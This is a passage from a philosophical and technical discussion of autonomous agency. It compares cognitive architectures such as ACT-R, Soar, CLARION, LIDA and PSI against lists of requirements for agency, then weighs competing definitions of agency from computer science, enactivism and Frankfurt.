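Researchers who wanted to build those three nursemaids could start from a *cognitive architecture*, a general design for the parts of thinking that stay the same across tasks, such as memory, learning and choosing the next step. Several have existed as working programs for decades. But Beaudoin and colleagues write that typical cognitive architectures are "not concerned with the requirements of autonomous agency" and don't necessarily deal with feelings, or with several sources of motivation under real-time constraints.

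The example is narrower than the claim, since an architecture could leave out motivation and still cope well with a changing world. We can judge the claim by looking at the requirements the field has listed for architectures, and then at what the architectures contain.

### The Newell Test

Allen Newell thought psychologists had focused so much on particular experiments that they neglected the mind as a whole. He complained, for instance, that theorists of short-term memory proposed limits on it without showing that a person with such a memory could function intelligently. In 1980 and 1990 he published two overlapping lists of thirteen constraints that a theory of the mind should satisfy. His approach is close to the designer stance, because it starts from what a mind must be able to do.

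In 2003, John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed Newell's constraints into twelve criteria, which they called the Newell Test. They used it to grade two theories. One was classical connectionism, which explains thinking in terms of networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. The other was ACT-R, Anderson's own architecture.

| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R | Related requirement of autonomous agency |
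|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better | – |
| Real-time performance | Worse | Best | Limited time |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better | Motives, in part |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed | – |
| Coping with error and the unexpected | Mixed | Better | A changing, unpredictable world |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed | – |
| Natural language | Better | Worse | – |
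| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse | – |
| Learning | Better | Better | – |
| Development from childhood | Better | Worse | – |
| Origin in evolution | Worst | Worst | – |
| Fit with the brain | Best | Worse | – |

Each theory has one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so the grades don't show which theory is better overall. They are best read as ranking a theory's strengths against its own weaknesses.

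The cognitive criteria overlap slightly with the requirements of autonomous agency. In explaining the fifth criterion, Anderson and Lebiere point out that the world can change in ways people neither expect nor control, which nearly matches part of the 2020 definition. The criterion of adaptive behaviour comes closest to motivation, because it requires that what people compute should serve their needs. But a theory could meet it with needs the theorist had written in, without explaining how a need produces a goal or what happens when two needs compete.

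Newell's 1990 list required a mind to operate autonomously within a social community, which the twelve criteria omit. He also counted motivation and emotion among the areas that a complete theory should eventually cover.

In *Poppering the Newell Test*, Taatgen (2004) objected that the test scores a theory on the areas it covers instead of on whether it rules out false predictions. The same objection applies to a list of agentic requirements. A theory could cover multiple motives, deadlines and interruptions and still wrongly predict when people interrupt themselves.

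### Requirements for general intelligence

*Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) derives twelve requirements for machines with human-level general intelligence from eight characteristics of the agent, its tasks and its environment. Laird and Wray considered these requirements necessary but not yet sufficient. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts both the characteristics and the requirements with small changes.

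In their version, the environment is complex, changing and open, with regularities on several time scales. Other agents affect how well the agent does. Its tasks can be complex, varied and new, and its interactions with them and the environment are complex but limited. It has limited computing resources and exists for a long time.

Laird and Wray's first requirement is that the agent have a fixed structure for all tasks, meaning it can take on new ones without reprogramming. The agent must also use symbols. Seven requirements concern knowledge, including beliefs about things the agent can't currently perceive, knowledge of how to control its activity, and knowledge about its own thinking. The last three are that it can deliberate with or without a limit, learn in diverse ways, and learn as it goes.

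These lists include most of the 2020 definition's description of the agent's circumstances. They also add a long existence, during which goals can be forgotten and later come due. But no item requires the agent to have motives. The agent has tasks, and the lists don't specify where they come from.

Adams and colleagues have a good reason for this. They adopt the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's standard, by which a machine with human-level intelligence could do most of the jobs that people do for pay. An employer needs a payroll clerk to learn new software, plan her week and cope when the printer breaks, but the employer supplies the purpose of the work. The job doesn't require her to have goals of her own, such as finishing early on Friday to see her brother.

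The charge that the field is "not concerned" with agentic requirements is too strong if it refers to time, computing resources and a changing world, but fair if it refers to having several top-level motives and generating goals.

### One ability, two specifications

Cognitive and agentic requirements may differ even when they concern the same ability. In a typical recall experiment, a volunteer studies twenty words and later writes down as many as she can. The experimenter decides when she should search her memory and what she should look for. A memory system meets the cognitive requirement if it returns the right items when cued.

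Suppose that on 1 March a man decides to renew his passport for a summer holiday. He has to apply within a hundred days, by 9 June, and in the meantime he has a job and two children to think about. Nobody will remind him about the passport. His memory has to bring up the goal without a prompt, at roughly the time it becomes urgent, and preferably when he can safely turn his attention to it.

A memory that is good at recall may be bad at this. In ACT-R, how easily the system can retrieve an item depends partly on how often and how recently it has used that item:

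B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−0.5)

Here tⱼ is the time since the *j*th use, and a higher B makes retrieval easier. If the man thought about his passport only once, and we measure time in days, B is 0 after one day and −2.3 after a hundred, so the goal is hardest to retrieve when he needs it most. The rule works well for facts because people often need again what they needed recently, but a goal can become more urgent while nobody is using it.

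ACT-R also makes an item easier to retrieve when it is connected with what the agent is attending to, so a poster of a beach might remind the man of his holiday in time. Without the poster, he needs a way to keep track of dormant goals, such as a habit of checking them every Sunday or a mechanism like Norman and Long's, in which a goal's priority for attention rises as its deadline approaches.

### ACT-R, Soar and the Common Model

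ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and the current goal. Each module keeps a little information in a *buffer*, and rules of the form "if the buffers contain this, do that" respond to the contents. The system compares all the rules with the buffers at once, but only one rule can act at a time. In the version that Anderson and Lebiere graded, the choice among rules that fit depends on their utility:

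U = PG − C

P is the estimated probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, C is the cost, and G is the value of the goal. Both cost and value are measured in time. Suppose that finding a plumber's number is worth 20 seconds. Searching through old messages has a 90% chance of success and takes 5 seconds, so its utility is 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13. Trying to remember the number has a 30% chance and takes 1 second, so its utility is 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5. The system will usually search the messages, but the choice is partly random, so it sometimes tries to remember the number instead.

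This theory explains how an agent chooses means, but not why anyone wants a plumber, because the modeller sets G. In 2008, Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen extended ACT-R so that it could pursue several goals at once, such as driving and dialling a phone, by giving the next turn to the goal that has waited longest. This divides the agent's time among its goals without weighing how much each one matters.

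Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, works by choosing one *operator*, or step, after another. If its knowledge doesn't determine which operator to choose, Soar reaches an *impasse* and sets a subgoal to resolve it. It can then store the solution as a new rule, so the same impasse needn't happen again. This is a very general way of producing derived goals, but the sequence begins with a task that somebody has supplied.

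Later versions of Soar can also learn from rewards, although a programmer decides what counts as rewarding. Robert Marinier, Laird and Richard Lewis built an experimental version that made *appraisals*, quick evaluations of an event, such as whether it was sudden and whether it helped or hindered the current goal. The program combined these into something like a feeling and used it as a reward. In a maze, it could learn from getting nearer to the exit as well as from reaching it.

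Most such appraisals depend on a goal the agent already has. News that the exit is close, for example, is good only for someone who wants to leave. But an agent could find sugar pleasant in itself before it had any goal involving it, and that appraisal might then give rise to one.

The Common Model of Cognition is deliberately incomplete, because it is meant to include only the features that researchers who build cognitive architectures agree are necessary (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*). Working memory connects the modules for perception, movement, facts and skills. The model makes one decision per cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in people, and it treats complex behaviour such as planning as a long series of these cycles. Researchers have proposed adding emotion and metacognition (thinking about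 one's own thinking), but have not reached a consensus on either.

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) notes that working memory in the original model contains only the agent's current goals and the state of its task. The paper proposes adding buffers that show how each module is doing, such as that a search of memory has failed or that an answer is on the tip of the tongue. It also proposes adding a memory for past episodes and a way to represent imaginary situations without confusing them with the real one.

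The new working memory buffer could include an assessment of how desirable something is. Laird and colleagues report that Sigma, an architecture developed by Rosenbloom and others, has such an assessment but that ACT-R and Soar have nothing like it. Beaudoin and colleagues cite Sigma as an example when they describe cognitive architectures as unconcerned with agency, so at least one of their examples doesn't fit the description perfectly.

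Still, the proposal is mostly about doing a task better. In one example, an instructor tells a one-armed robot to put the leftovers in the refrigerator. The robot opens the door, puts in one item, closes the door, and repeats this until everything is inside. When the instructor tells it to improve, it recalls the sequence, notices that it kept closing a door it was about to reopen, and learns to leave the door open until all the items are inside. The instructor chose the task and decided that the robot should do it better.

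Metacognition could have its own motives, such as wanting to stop daydreaming, but *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly investigated what metacognitive goals are. An account of these goals would matter to a theory of agency because meta-management must control thinking for some purpose.

### CLARION, LIDA and PSI

Other architectures have motivation built in. Ron Sun's CLARION has a subsystem of separate drives, such as getting food, avoiding danger and belonging to a group. A drive's strength can depend on both the agent's deficit and what is nearby, as in some of the rules Tyrrell tested. A metacognitive subsystem then sets goals based on the drives. CLARION therefore meets the requirement for several sources of motivation and describes how a motivator leads to a goal.

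CLARION deals less thoroughly with time. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) note that it has done well on tasks with time pressure, but that the published descriptions mostly concern how long individual modules take to respond. CLARION's designers told them it could do more than the publications suggested.

LIDA, by Stan Franklin and colleagues, grew out of a program that negotiated new postings for US Navy sailors, considering both Navy policies and the sailors' preferences. On each cycle, small programs assemble groups of related information that compete for attention. The system broadcasts the most urgent group to the rest of the architecture, which uses it to learn and to choose an action. Feelings, which Franklin and colleagues treat as LIDA's source of motivation, help determine which group wins.

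This competition partly serves as an attention filter, but it has no threshold that rises when the agent is busy. According to Thórisson and Helgasson, LIDA admits one group on every cycle, regardless of how much computing power is available. It can learn reflex-like alarms that respond faster than a normal cycle, but it schedules tasks by counting its own cycles, which are an imprecise measure of time.

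PSI may be the closest of the six to an agentic theory. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner introduced it by imagining a small steam-driven vehicle on an island, where it has to find fuel and water. Besides these bodily needs, the agent needs company, certainty about its surroundings and a sense of competence. An unmet need gives the agent a motive to reach a situation that it has learned will satisfy the need.

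In PSI, an agent chooses among motives partly by multiplying the strength of each need by the expected chance of satisfying it. The active motive gets a bonus, called the *selection threshold*, which prevents dithering. In an example with invented numbers, the vehicle is looking for fuel. Its need for fuel is 6 and its chance of finding some is 50%, so fuel scores 3. Its need for water is 5 and the chance is 70%, so water scores 3.5. A bonus of 1 raises fuel's score to 4, so the vehicle keeps looking for fuel until water becomes more pressing or easier to find.

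Needs also affect how the agent thinks. When a need is urgent, PSI perceives and plans faster but in less detail, so a vehicle that badly needs water may drive past a spring it would otherwise have noticed. Joscha Bach developed the theory further and built a version called MicroPsi.

The table compares what each of the six architectures itself provides, because a programmer can add almost anything to any of them.

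| Requirement | ACT-R | Soar | Common Model | CLARION | LIDA | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several top-level motives | Partly: can run several goals, all supplied | Partly: can learn from several rewards, all supplied | No: contains goals but not their sources | Yes: has separate drives | Yes: has several kinds of feeling | Yes: has separate needs |
| Generating its own goals | No: rules produce subgoals | No: impasses produce subgoals | No: leaves the origin of goals open | Yes: sets goals in light of drives | Partly: feelings make some outcomes attractive | Yes: unmet needs produce motives |
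| Limited time | Partly: predicts response times, but deadlines don't guide control | Partly: often fast enough, but deadlines don't guide control | Partly: specifies the length of a cycle | Partly: copes with some time pressure | Partly: has fast alarms, but no clock | Partly: urgency speeds up thinking |
| Limited processing | Partly: one rule acts at a time, whatever the load | Partly: one operator at a time, but no limit on input | Partly: one decision per cycle | Partly: filters information by relevance | Partly: admits one group of information per cycle | Yes: thinks in less detail under pressure |
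| Changing, unpredictable world | Partly: new perceptions can trigger different rules | Yes: has controlled aircraft in a large simulation | Partly: perception updates working memory | Partly: learns as conditions change | Yes: reassesses the situation every cycle | Yes: uncertainty prompts exploration |

None of these six architectures has a mechanism specifically for adaptive opponents, so the table has no row for them. An agent built on any of the six would have to learn to recognise a cheat, or get the knowledge from its programmer.

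The architectures differ much more in the rows for motives and goals than in the rows for time and the environment. Beaudoin and colleagues' claim therefore reasonably describes ACT-R, Soar and the Common Model, as long as it is about motivation. CLARION and PSI are exceptions, which the claim allows because it is only about *typical* architectures.

### Scoring architectures for autonomy

Thórisson and Helgasson compared nine architectures by how well they would support autonomy. They imagined a robot that has to explore places as different as Mars and the Amazon jungle, without knowing in advance where it will land. It would have to deal with threats before it was too late, decide what to process when it couldn't process everything, learn, and improve its own ways of learning. They gave each architecture up to five points for each of these abilities, and described how far it takes account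 of passing time:

| Architecture | Points out of 20 | Takes account of passing time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | 17 | Yes |
| CLARION | 15 | To a limited extent |
| LIDA | 15 | To a limited extent |
| NARS | 15 | Yes, by the order of events |
| OSCAR | 9 | Mainly in its reasoning |
| Ymir | 8 | Yes |
| Soar | 7 | No |
| AKIRA | 7 | No |
| ACT-R | 6 | No |

The reviewers assigned the points by their own judgement, because no common test existed and researchers had tried the architectures on different tasks. They call Ikon Flux's top score only indicative, because nobody had yet evaluated the architecture thoroughly. Ikon Flux had also influenced a project in which Thórisson was involved, but he had also created Ymir, which scored only 8.

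Thórisson and Helgasson gave ACT-R no points for real-time operation, which was its best grade on Anderson and Lebiere's Newell Test. The two assessments use the term differently, so they don't contradict each other. Anderson and Lebiere asked whether a model of a person would respond as fast as the person does, while Thórisson and Helgasson asked whether the passage of time affects how the system controls itself. A model could correctly predict that a pilot takes 600 milliseconds to press a button and still have no way to respond faster when only 400 are available.

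They also say that Soar cannot, in principle, operate in real time, because its cycles vary in length and its design depends on having enough computing power to process everything that comes in. Yet Soar programs had flown simulated aircraft in an Air Force exercise with 5,000 agents, some of them human pilots. Soar kept up in that simulation, but this doesn't show that it would cope if information arrived faster than it could process it.

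Motivation isn't one of the four abilities, so CLARION gets no points just for having drives. The imaginary robot receives its high-level goals before it lands, and Thórisson and Helgasson count a system as autonomous if it learns to pursue such goals better in conditions nobody foresaw. In NARS, too, the original goals come from outside, and the system derives others from them. An architecture could score 20 in this comparison without generating a top-level motive. The review is therefore good evidence about how architectures handle limited time and resources, but it doesn't test motivation, which the field's lists most often leave out.

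### Is it safe to leave motivation out?

Beaudoin and colleagues call purely cognitive architectures an important starting point, because simpler requirements make a design easier to build and analyse. Defenders of these architectures could also point to differences in research aims. Langley (2009) distinguishes research that models the unchanging aspects of human cognition from research that aims to build intelligent agents, but insists that the two are compatible. Someone modelling how people do mental arithmetic can reasonably take the goal as given, because an experimenter asked the volunteers to add the numbers.

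Physicists simplify similarly when they calculate how a ball falls without air resistance. They can add the resistance later as another force, and their account of gravity will still be true. Leaving out motivation is equally safe if a designer can later add a module that generates goals and passes them to the existing architecture, without changing anything else.

The reply is that motives change what every other part has to do. luccogzest holds that autonomous agency explains why a mind needs its intelligent capacities and how they must fit together. The passport example supports this for memory, and the robot with the leftovers shows how it could also be true of learning and planning. The robot has learned to leave the refrigerator open while there is more food on the counter, which is sensible if it only ever puts food away. But if it also has a motive to answer the door, the bell might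 ring when it has put away two dishes out of five, and the milk would get warm while it talked to a neighbour. It therefore also has to learn which steps are safe to leave half done, and its plans need places where it can stop.

Perception raises the same issue. Laird told Thórisson and Helgasson's team that attention belongs on the perceptual side and so is not central to Soar. They replied that attention is of little use if the agent's goals and internal state can't influence it. An agent with only one task can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it, but an agent with several motives can't, because something irrelevant to the task may matter a great deal to another motive. For example, a man looking for his keys should still notice a fire.

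Some architectures do give motivation this wider role. Davis and Gwatkin (2010), in *robo-CAMAL*, describe a mobile robot whose motivational mechanism schedules the rest of its higher-level thinking, including when it updates its perceptions, revises its beliefs and reconsiders its goals. Each goal has an importance, which can fall when every available plan fails. The robot doesn't generate its own top-level motives, because its goals come from a set that a user can change only while the robot is switched off. Motivation can therefore shape perception and planning even in a machine whose goals are all supplied. PSI's coarser perception under pressure is another example. But designers chose to build these systems this way, so the examples show that motivation can affect the other parts of an architecture, not whether it must.

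How hard it is to add motivation later is partly a practical question. Thórisson and Helgasson think that adding a neglected ability to a finished architecture is extremely difficult, and probably impossible in very large systems if the new ability must be closely co-ordinated with the old ones. Laird and Wray, in a passage quoted by Adams and colleagues, similarly warned that an architecture that meets some requirements may not be extendable to meet the rest while still meeting the original ones. But Soar's developers added learning from rewards and episodic memory long after the original design, and Soar still works. Neither addition required Soar to abandon its current task for an unrelated goal, though, and that ability should be the hardest to add.

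A direct test would be to connect a set of drives like CLARION's to ACT-R's goal buffer, leave the other modules unchanged, and put the resulting system in charge of the nursery. If it kept most of the babies safe, motivation would look much more like air resistance, something a theory can leave out at first and add later. If the designers had to rewrite its memory to keep track of neglected babies, and its perception to watch for ditches while it planned a recharge, then leaving out motivation would have hidden part of what those modules have to do.

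Whether the simplification is harmless also depends on how long the agent has to manage by itself. A volunteer in a ten-minute memory experiment may have parked at a meter with an hour left, and a model of her recall can safely ignore this. If the session overruns by fifty minutes, she may start glancing at the clock and forgetting words, and the model will need to account for the meter.

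## Are the requirements necessary or sufficient?

A requirement is *necessary* for autonomous agency if nothing can be an autonomous agent without meeting it. The list is *sufficient* if anything that meets every requirement is an autonomous agent. How well the list satisfies either test depends on its purpose, which Beaudoin and colleagues leave open to three readings.

If the list is a *definition* of autonomous agency, one autonomous agent that lacked an item would refute it. If it is a *description* of the conditions that people and similar agents face, an agent on another planet that lacked an item wouldn't refute it, but it would be false if people turned out to have only one motive each. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest this reading when they write that H-CogAff is designed to meet the "human" requirements. If the list is a *research agenda* for what theorists should explain, it could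 be unfruitful but not false. It would at least fill a gap, since Wong (2025) complains that the literature gives reasons for treating artificial systems as agents without asking whether or how artificial agency is possible.

Suppose someone writes that a cook has to get several hot dishes to the table at once with one oven. This fails as a definition, because someone who makes one cold soup is still a cook. But it describes restaurant cooks well and is a useful brief for anyone designing a kitchen.

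### Removing one requirement at a time

If an agent without some requirement is still an agent and merely needs fewer mechanisms, the requirement isn't necessary.

Suppose a father's only aim is to find his missing son, and he eats only to keep up his strength for the search. He no longer has to weigh one top-level motive against another, but he still makes plans and drops false leads. It would be odd to say that he stopped being an agent when he lost his other interests, such as gardening. Covrigaru and Lindsay would deny that he is autonomous, but he differs from their chess program because he will probably return to those interests if he finds his son. A fair test would need an agent that formed its one aim for itself and could never form another, and few people have firm intuitions about such an agent.

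A person who could instantly work out every consequence of every action would not need an attention filter, rules of thumb, or commitments that save thought. She would still have motives, and she could still be in only one place at a time. It seems she would still be an agent, because otherwise every improvement in people's thinking would bring them a little closer to losing their agency.

**A wholly benign world.** A guest at a good hotel doesn't have to look out for danger, but she still decides whether to swim or read. In an even more benign world, where every wish came true as soon as she had it, she could still want things but would never have to act to get them, so she would have no occasion to exercise her agency.

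An agent that knew how the world would respond to anything it did could plan its whole life in advance. It would still have chosen its plan, even though it would never need to monitor or revise it.

Removing the ability to generate goals makes a bigger difference. If the father could only look for what others told him to find, he might still search superbly, but he would not be autonomous in Beaudoin's sense. There is therefore the strongest case for treating the generation and pursuit of motives as necessary. The other items look more like conditions that explain why an agent needs particular mechanisms.

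### Agents and their surroundings

This result suggests that the list mixes properties of agents, such as the ability to generate goals, with properties of environments, such as rapid change and unfriendliness. If the definition required all of these, a woman might stop being an autonomous agent when she checked into the hotel and become one again when she left.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, accept a similar consequence. They hold that a system is an agent only relative to an environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. This is plausible for the robot, which can do nothing useful there, but less plausible for the hotel guest.

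A better reply is that autonomous agency is a *capacity*, and the definition's reference to the world specifies what it is a capacity for. A watch can be waterproof while it lies in a drawer. Similarly, the guest is still able to manage her motives in a difficult world, even though she doesn't have to this week. This fits the wording of the list, which requires only that the world be "not necessarily" friendly.

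The reply makes the definition harder to apply, because we have to know what the agent would do in other circumstances. Somebody who had spent her whole life in the hotel might lack the capacity, although she looked just like the other guests. The woman with unlimited computation would have the capacity only if she could cope after losing that computation, and a mind that had always examined every possibility might be unable to.

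### A bacterium, a slime mould and a firm

A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison. Its energy is limited, its surroundings change, and it can't foresee or control most of what happens. It seems to meet many of the listed requirements, yet we hardly need a theory of distraction and conflicting plans to explain its behaviour.

The list requires complex motives, which may exclude the bacterium. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde explain in *Defining Agency* that the bacterium detects only whether a concentration is rising or falling, and has no access to the layout of the space it swims through. Beaudoin and colleagues also define motivators as having at least a tendency to distract executive functions, which a bacterium doesn't have.

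But this second way of excluding the bacterium is partly circular. Executive functions are part of a design, so if motives distract them by definition, the list assumes some of the architecture it is meant to justify. A better definition of "complex" would not mention any mechanism. For example, a complex motive might be one that can persist while inactive and lead to different subgoals in different situations. A bacterium's attraction to sugar presumably does neither.

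Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, discusses a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find its way through a maze. It sends tubes down every path, then withdraws from the unsuccessful ones until it connects the food sources by the shortest route. If researchers cut that route, it finds the next best. According to Hallgren, a developmental biologist would see clear goal-directed behaviour, a control theorist would see minimal agency, and a computer scientist would see optimisation without real agency. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent at all. The control theorist's model has one equation for each stretch of tube *i*:

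dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in that stretch, ρᵢ* is the density that feedback pushes it towards, and the sum covers the neighbouring stretches *j*. The constant α sets the strength of the feedback, and β sets the strength of the flow between neighbours. No term represents a route or a goal.

For Hallgren, calling something an agent means choosing a model, which should be judged by how well it predicts. A designer can accept this and still ask which mechanisms the mould has, because the models make different predictions. For instance, the cognitive scientist's model implies that solving one maze won't help the mould with the next.

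The mould explores all the paths at once, with no central process that can consider only a few of them. An organism can therefore cope with limited resources and a changing world without the limited parallelism that Beaudoin and colleagues derive from the requirements. Their derivation seems to hold only for motives complex enough to require planning.

A firm meets the requirements better. A bakery company may aim to make a profit, keep a promise to its staff and never use palm oil. It has one oven, a rent deadline and competitors, and its board can adopt new aims, such as opening a café. The board can discuss only a few matters at each meeting, so a scandal might crowd out everything else for months.

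If the ban on palm oil stays in the company's rules after every director and baker has left, it is hard to attribute that motive to the people in the firm rather than to the firm itself. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that an account of agency based on intentions can't establish that such groups are autonomous agents, while the enactive account described below can. The design-based approach can include them too, because it classifies systems by how they are organised, not by what they are made of. The list doesn't mention consciousness, so anyone who thinks an agent must be conscious will still find it insufficient.

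### Definitions from computer science

Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Their definitions can therefore include very simple systems.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it will detect. A payroll program doesn't, because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and it runs once and then stops until somebody runs it again. A spell checker that runs on command is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might be.

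The thermostat fails the 2020 list because it has only one goal and can't generate another. Franklin and Graesser place "multiple, conflicting drives" at the high end of agency, so they treat such drives as a matter of degree, whereas Beaudoin and colleagues include them in their definition. The best design-based reply is that the definitions have different purposes. Franklin and Graesser wanted to define the broadest class of agents, admitted that this class was too large to be useful, and suggested adding properties to define narrower ones. The 2020 list can serve as one such addition.

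Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, proposed a "weak notion" of agency for computer systems, with four properties:

- **Autonomy**: the system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability**: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- **Reactivity**: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time.
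- **Pro-activeness**: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of agency, which adds mental concepts such as belief and intention. A program that haggles with airlines for a cheap ticket could have all four properties of their weaker notion even if every goal came from its user, so they would count it as an agent, but it would not be an autonomous agent under the 2020 list. A robot alone on a distant moon, with many motives of its own and nobody to talk to, would meet the 2020 list but not Wooldridge and Jennings's definition. A designer would reply that an agent needs to communicate only where there is somebody worth communicating with, so this requirement should come from studying the environment and not from the definition of an agent. But Wooldridge and Jennings were describing software that often has to work with other software,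 so it was reasonable for them to include communication.

### The enactive account

The enactive tradition explains minds by starting from how living things maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues belong to it, and they propose three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient:

- **Individuality**: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line. Gas in a container fails this condition, because only the container gives it a boundary.
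- **Interactional asymmetry**: the system itself adjusts how it interacts with its environment. A kitten fails while its mother warms it, because the mother is doing the adjusting.
- **Normativity**: the system makes these adjustments according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease fail, although the person's own body produces them.

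A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three requirements. On this view, life isn't necessary for agency, but it is sufficient, at least where an organism must regulate its interactions to stay alive.

The second condition is hard to state precisely. An agent need not supply the energy for its action, since a gliding bird uses the wind. It need not dominate the interaction either, since a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff move in much the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore write:

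dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations describe how the agent's state, S, and the environment's state, E, affect each other under a set of conditions, Q. These equations are symmetrical, and the third adds the asymmetry because the agent changes one of those conditions, p, during some interval T. By jumping, the diver changes the condition from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that it is often up to the modeller which quantities count as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

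They then define an agent as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interactions in ways that help keep some of those processes going. The bakery seems to fit, because sales pay for flour and wages, which make more baking possible.

A hypothetical robot gardener tends roses, protects a neighbour's cat and is painting a mural. It generates these motives itself, and none serves another. It also faces deadlines, slugs and a flat battery, so it meets every clause of the 2020 list. But its parts last just as well whether or not it acts, and it does not value survival as an end in itself. It may acquire survival as a derived goal, since it can't finish the mural if somebody scraps it.

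The robot is an autonomous agent under the list but not under the enactive account, which requires that an agent's identity be "jeopardized" in some way and that its norms come from within. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside shouldn't count as a model of agency. They suggest that the threatened identity need not be a living body and could be an organised set of habits, so the robot might qualify if its habits faded without practice and its actions helped maintain them.

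This view is attractive because it explains why failure matters to the agent itself. A bacterium that stops finding food dies, whereas a robot that lets the roses die may have failed only by somebody else's standard. Design-based theorists reply that self-maintenance explains too few human motives. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, but she is endangering her body. Enactivists can answer that she is maintaining a political identity. But if any lasting commitment counts as an identity to maintain, the robot's commitment to its mural may count too. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactivists define value and normativity, and the hunger striker shows why the definition matters.

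The two sides also disagree about what goes on inside an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the agent as a whole must drive its action, rather than a separate module, though they leave the status of reflexes open. Sloman's kitten is therefore a doubtful case, because a single mechanism generates its motive to pounce. A designer can reply that the rest of the mind then assesses the motive and accepts or rejects it. The robot still has to choose between the roses and the cat when both need help, whatever we decide about its stake in its own existence.

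### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stop taking it. The *unwilling* addict wants to act on her desire to stop. This is a *second-order volition*, a desire about which desire should move her to act. The *wanton* addict doesn't care which desire moves her to act. Frankfurt held that the wanton is not a person, and he classed young children and all non-human animals as wantons too.

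Frankfurt didn't conclude that wantons never act, and in a later paper he allowed that even a spider can act. Endorsement is therefore his condition for being a person. If we also treat it as a condition for full autonomy, the wanton addict and the cat aren't fully autonomous, though both can meet the requirements on the 2020 list.

The best reply is to treat endorsement as a capacity that an architecture may have. In H-CogAff, meta-management could assess a motive and try to strengthen or weaken it. The unwilling addict would then be in a state much like perturbance, because her motive to take the drug keeps disrupting her thinking despite her efforts to weaken it. The list of requirements doesn't include meta-management, which seems right for a theory that covers cats, but a theory of human autonomy needs more than the list.

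Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account in 1975 on the grounds that a second-order volition is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants any more than the desire for the drug does. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids relying on a second desire alone. He proposes that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs, can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and can revise or endorse them as a result. He calls these conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary.

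The table applies each account to six cases. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Case | 2020 list | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings | Barandiaran and colleagues | Frankfurt (as a person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | No, if motives must be complex | Yes | Not a computer system | Yes | No |
| Ticket-buying program | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
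| Firm | Probably | Probably | Not a computer system | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Robot with no stake in survival | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it communicates | No | Only if it has second-order volitions |
| Wanton addict | Yes | Yes | Not a computer system | Yes | No |

### Is the list too human?

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue that human intuitions have shaped definitions of agents too strongly, and that words like "belief" and "goal" can hide the mathematical operations an AI system performs. They reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which currently arguably means only living organisms.

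The 2020 list can be criticised for treating features of human minds as requirements of agency. It was developed to explain grief, infatuation and worry, and the agent it describes, with several complex motives and too little capacity to consider them, closely resembles a busy person. A mind that ran a thousand lines of thought in parallel might have little need for the interruption that the list emphasises.

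But the list is more general than a description of human life. It leaves out language, friendship, childhood and ageing, and many of its conditions apply to a crow or a Mars rover. The objection is therefore strong against using the list as a universal definition, but not against using it to describe human-like agents. As a research agenda, the list would benefit from more studies of agents unlike us. An octopus, for example, has most of its neurons in its arms, so it may divide control in a way that a theory based on people would miss.

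The charge about hidden mathematics is less serious for a design-based theory. An engineer can describe a program as sorting names and also describe the electrical states that do the sorting. Talk of goals is an obstacle only if it replaces an account of the mechanism, and the designer stance requires one.

### A threshold or a profile

Many of these disputes assume that a system either is an agent or isn't. Dung instead gives each system a *profile* on five dimensions:

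- **Goal-directedness**: how far it seeks or maintains certain states, and whether it chooses actions by working out the value of their outcomes.
- **Autonomy**: whether it can start acting without a prompt, and how far it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy**: how far it can affect the world without help.
- **Planning**: how far ahead it can plan, using means it has learned.
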